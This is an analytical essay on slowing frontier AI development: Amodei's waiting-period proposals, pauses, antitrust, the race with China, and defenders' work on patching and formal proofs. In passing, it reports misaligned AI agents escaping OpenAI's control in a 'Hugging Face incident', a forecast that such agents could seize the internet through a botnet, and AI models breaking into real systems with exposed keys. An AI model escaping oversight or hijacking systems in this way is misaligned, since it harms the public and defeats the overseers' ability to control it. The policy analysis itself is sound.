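Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow may protect those companies from competition. Khan warns that compulsory audits and evaluations could act as a toll on any start-up that tries to reach the frontier. California's revenue threshold reduces this risk by sparing small developers the heaviest duties, but it also means that a small company with an unusually dangerous model faces lighter requirements.

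Large companies could also shape the tests. OpenAI wants the testing centre to develop its measures of AI-driven research with developers, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines such a measure effectively defines what counts as dangerous. But excluding the companies would not work, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology. Khan would let the companies contribute, but the agency would publish its methods, have independent researchers validate them and keep the final say.

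The same shortage of experts encourages people to move between government, research and industry. One of the thirteen contributors to Carnegie's report on California's law has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses all three moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its conclusions. Khan recommends barring government evaluators from decisions about their former employers and requiring them to wait before taking a job in the industry. Such rules make government jobs less attractive, so an agency that adopts them may have to pay more to hire the same people.

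## Slowing development and preparing for the spread of capabilities

A legislature can take years to create a new power over AI developers, while their models' measured abilities double in about four months. If better procedures can't close that gap, the remaining options are for developers to slow the growth of capabilities or for society to prepare to withstand them. Slowing down gives people time to fix software and write laws, but they still have to do that work, and open-weight models will eventually spread most abilities to anyone who wants them.

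### Pacing, pauses and bans

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause stops development for a set period or until developers meet some condition. A ban forbids a kind of system indefinitely. Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

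The table compares a six-month pause with pacing that lengthens the doubling time from 4.2 to 8 months. Both are illustrations, and nobody has proposed these exact figures.

| Policy | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 7.2 times | about 50 times |
| Six-month pause, then the old rate | 2.7 times | about 20 times |
| Pacing, with an eight-month doubling time | 2.8 times | 8 times |

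The pause and the slower rate have almost the same effect in the first year, but the pause then ends and growth returns to its old speed. A pause could also achieve less than the table suggests if researchers keep inventing better methods during it and apply them all at once afterwards. However, an inspector can check a pause more easily than a slower rate, because finding out whether a company is training a model is simpler than finding out how fast its models are improving.

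Supporters of pacing disagree about the right speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball as saying that he and most of the supporters he knew wanted to slow development temporarily, but to a rate still much faster than today's. Such a slowdown would only limit a future acceleration, so institutions that can't keep up now would fall further behind.

### The employees' letter

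On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems.

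*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown. By early August it had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). In a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz), OpenAI said that AI-driven acceleration might one day be so fast that the world would need to pace it.

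Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why the employees turned to a government. Even if two companies would both rather slow down together than race, each has a reason to race whatever its rival does. Racing lets it take the lead if the rival slows down, and keeps it from falling behind if the rival races. A rule that binds both companies removes the problem, provided each can see that the other is complying.

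### Amodei's plans

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for moving from tools to an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He had also seen in the Hugging Face incident how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one chief executive's prediction, and no public test has measured anything like it.

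His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Companies would let evaluators work inside them, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it committed to doing so.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

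1. Companies assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, internal use or training that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.
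5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The first three resemble proposals that other companies and legislators have made. The last two are new because they would limit the speed of development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

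### How a waiting period would work

Under the fourth principle, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

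Under this wording, staff could still test the model during the wait, use it for safety research or give it to people who defend software. Safety researchers would therefore have the strongest model before capability researchers did. But much work serves both safety and capability research. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, makes a model safer and speeds up the next one, so somebody would have to decide which projects count as capability research.

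annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids that judgment by barring all internal use except safety testing. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, and the wait would start on that day. Because any change to the parameters changes the hash, the company could not start the clock with one version and then use another. A new wait would apply once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete one, so a company couldn't escape by improving its models in small steps. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a particular incident.

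This stricter rule has greater drawbacks. A company would be unable to use its best model for ordinary coding for weeks, and defenders would also have to wait for it unless the law exempted them.

The speed limit could also take other forms. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting companies do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. In the long term, the group would prefer that independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year, and nobody can yet measure such risks to within a percentage point.

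### How much time it would buy

Amodei argues that safety researchers could greatly reduce the risk if pacing delayed models from reaching critical levels of capability by a year or two. The waiting period he proposes would delay them much less, according to two analyses that use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
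|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The first two columns of delays are median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and the last column is from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The two analyses agree partly because they share a model, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

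Waiting to use a new model delays research only briefly, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/r) days. For example, a 60-day wait for a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast delays progress by 20 days. Over six generations of models, that adds up to 120 days. The wait delays progress most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the wait is most needed.

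Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day delay hopelessly inadequate. Even if six generations of models were each delayed by the full 14 days, the total would be 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop. He now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h. Lifland is less critical, partly because the experiment lets Anthropic practise the technique before a law requires it.

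### Whether people would use the time well

Amodei's case for using the time depends on how much AI has changed. He says that when campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can reproduce and learn from. The events of the summer support this. OpenAI could examine what its agents had done when they escaped, so it extended its monitoring and rewrote its rules for on-duty staff.

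Delaying development is most useful when it gives someone time to finish a specific task. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security against theft and the quality of its alignment work. Lifland calculates that this six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. The delay barely slows AI development, but it gives the security team six more weeks before there is a stronger model to steal.

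Extra time can also run out before the work is done. Defenders spent most of their head start with Mythos Preview finding flaws rather than fixing them. VandeHei and Allen point out that no new laws had passed 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay. A 126-day delay would help a company rewrite its monitoring rules but would cover only a small part of a three-year legislative process.

Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long the technical work will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a large difference. Lifland thinks researchers will need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI's help. Nobody has solved the problem, so there is no past case to base an estimate on. If Lifland is right, pacing is useful mainly because it makes later measures possible, such as an international agreement to slow down for longer.

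### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei probably means what he says but objects to letting companies police themselves. Karpf argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any of it later. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf prefers government enforcement and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's view that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies.

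The November outline answers part of Karpf's objection. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, since one defector could put the public at risk, and he proposed a legal power to block even internal use of a model. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. The objection still applies to who designs the rules, because companies are writing the most detailed drafts.

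David Sacks, the Trump adviser, criticizes the plan from the opposite direction, calling it "regulatory capture". He argues that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but a small company that adapts many models can't. This is a good argument against applying the rules to everyone, but a much weaker one against rules that apply only above a high level of spending or capability. The waiting period in particular would burden the leaders most, because a company that isn't advancing the frontier wouldn't have to wait.

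However, exempting small developers has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and customise with few guardrails.

Sacks would rely on liability, so that companies pay for the harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Europe's strict product liability rules start on December 9. An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to predict which test score is dangerous. But it applies only after the harm, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. If a botnet caused $300 billion in damage and the company responsible was worth $100 billion, the victims would bear two-thirds of the loss, and the company would have too little reason to prevent it. Amodei therefore wants both liability and regulation.

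### Antitrust law

Sacks has also told the companies to slow down by themselves if they are worried. The prisoner's dilemma makes that unlikely. Agreeing to slow down together is legally risky because US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output, even if they believe the limit is in the public interest.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but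 welcomed official guidance.

They have reason to be cautious, because an exemption for safety talks could also protect an agreement to raise prices or delay a cheaper product. A statutory limit on the pace of development would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also pass a narrower measure first. Saunders (2026) says in *AIPolitics 29* that a bill with the antitrust protection the companies wanted already existed in September, when the House leadership was preparing a vote on power bills.

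### Competition with China

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in September and warned about China. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer.

This objection is serious because American developers have a short lead. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability. If Gould and Bostock's estimate is right, a 60-day waiting period would delay American developers by more than 93 days by the time they reached superintelligence. Their real lead may be longer, because they have stronger models that they haven't released.

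Amodei's answer is to slow China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protecting model parameters from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American lead in computing power gives some room to slow down. About 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Slower American releases would also slow Chinese developers if they depend heavily on distillation, but public evidence doesn't show how heavily they do.

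Lifland doubts that these measures can provide the years he thinks are necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would risk more of the lead in the hope of a larger reward, and it depends on whether each country can verify what the other is doing. So far, the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an inspection regime.

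Some critics think competition rules out any slowdown, even within one country. In June, the critic Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Three months later, Musk backed the direction of the plan in Amodei's essay. But backing an essay doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and the only delays companies have accepted so far are ones they chose for themselves.

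### How long restrictions at the frontier help

A developer can restrict its own model, but it can't stop others from reaching the same ability later. In October, Barry found that the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Restricting a closed model can therefore keep an ability from people who rely on open models for roughly that long.

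The estimate is an average over many tests, so some abilities arrive sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network only a few months after Mythos Preview did. Someone who steals a closed model's parameters gets its capabilities immediately.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%. Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, as one would expect if most hacking skill comes from general coding skill. Since November 4, anyone has been able to download the model and train it on the missing material.

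The step was still worthwhile, because unskilled criminals are less likely to retrain a model than to use it as released. It shows that a developer of open-weight models can take some precautions before release, while it still controls the model. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison, though it wants action against large-scale distillation. A ban in one country would not remove copies that people had already downloaded or stop developers elsewhere from releasing models.

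### The race to fix the PHP flaws

When a capability spreads, the outcome depends on whether defenders can repair their systems before attackers exploit them. Publishing a fix lets defenders install it, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

In a simple model of patching, half of the remaining vulnerable sites install a fix every h days, and attackers need t days after the fix is published to build an exploit. The share of sites still vulnerable when the exploit is ready is then 2^(−t/h). If h is seven days, an attacker who needs five days finds 61% of sites still vulnerable, and one who needs a single day finds 91%. To bring the share back to 61%, defenders would also have to become five times faster, cutting h to 1.4 days.

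The formula doesn't cover a flaw that becomes known before a fix exists, when every site is vulnerable. People feared this in October with PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers published emergency patches on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). But word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people worried that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts.

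By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The break-ins showed that attackers had working exploits within five days. The lack of reported mass attacks suggests that emergency patching and limited access protected most of the important sites, though five days is too short to rule out quieter break-ins or later attacks on unpatched sites.

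Defenders had the advantage in this case because they found the flaws first, the software had active maintainers, and the danger was well known enough for large organisations to act at once. Defenders facing a flaw in an obscure industrial controller would have none of these advantages. The PHP flaws were also among many disclosed that month, which some people called "Black October". Lambert expects the steep rise in disclosed vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

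### What helps defenders

Early access to strong models is the quickest way to help defenders. Researchers found both PHP flaws by using closed models to look for them before attackers did. Access does more good when it comes with money and staff for repairs, since finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them.

Faster patching protects against attackers who start from published fixes. The exploits in Lee's Firefox test needed only one click, and the browser has more than 200 million users. Developers could reduce that danger by delivering each fix at almost the same moment they publish it. Automatic installation shortens h in the formula above. Some systems will always take longer, though, because a hospital can't let a machine restart itself during an operation.

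A third approach uses formal proofs to remove flaws before anyone can look for them. Testing runs a program on only some inputs, so an untested input may still break it. A formal proof shows that the program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. A small, trusted program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, even if it was an AI model.

Until recently, such proofs took too long for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a project with a partner called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found.

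The proofs cover only what they state. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover longer inputs, other kinds of error or stolen passwords, and AI models entered most of the real systems they reached last summer through exposed passwords and keys. But within those limits, a proof remains valid as models improve. A better model may get past a filter or an alarm, but it can't find a memory error where there is none. Proofs therefore let defenders stop racing attackers over one class of flaw, which faster patching can't do.

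Other measures help organisations that can't do this work themselves. Amodei recommends strengthening the software that the internet depends on, giving technical support to operators of critical infrastructure and replacing their oldest systems. These measures would build the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Preparation for AI systems that escape their developers' control is much less advanced. Amodei's suggestions include ways to detect and shut down such systems, but they are still mostly research projects.

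### The defender's window

OpenAI calls the time in which defenders can use stronger models than attackers have the "defender's window". At the current gap in cybersecurity, the window for a new ability lasts about half a year. Relying on it means making four assumptions, some better supported than others.

The first is that the right defenders get access at the start. Security companies and large technology firms usually do, but CISA's two-month wait for Mythos Preview shows that public agencies may not. The second is that attackers don't get the same ability early by stealing a model, bypassing its safeguards or using an open-weight model that is unusually good at hacking.

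The third assumption is that defenders can finish the repairs before the window closes. The PHP maintainers did, but the slow progress on the flaws that Mythos Preview found suggests that many projects won't. Some repairs take far longer than half a year, no matter who does them. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so there is still time. But a patch can't fix the mathematics, and replacing an encryption standard worldwide takes years.

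Finally, the window leads to lasting safety only if serious flaws become scarce. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders have to start again with every release. Rewriting old software and proving parts of it correct would reduce the number of flaws faster than patching them one at a time.

Slowing the frontier can shorten the time defenders have with each new ability before attackers get it. If the leading developers lost four months and open-weight developers lost none, a gap of six and a half months between them would shrink to two and a half. Amodei's waiting period avoids some of this because it restricts only the use of a new model for building better ones. During those 60 to 90 days, a company could let defenders search for flaws and maintainers fix them.
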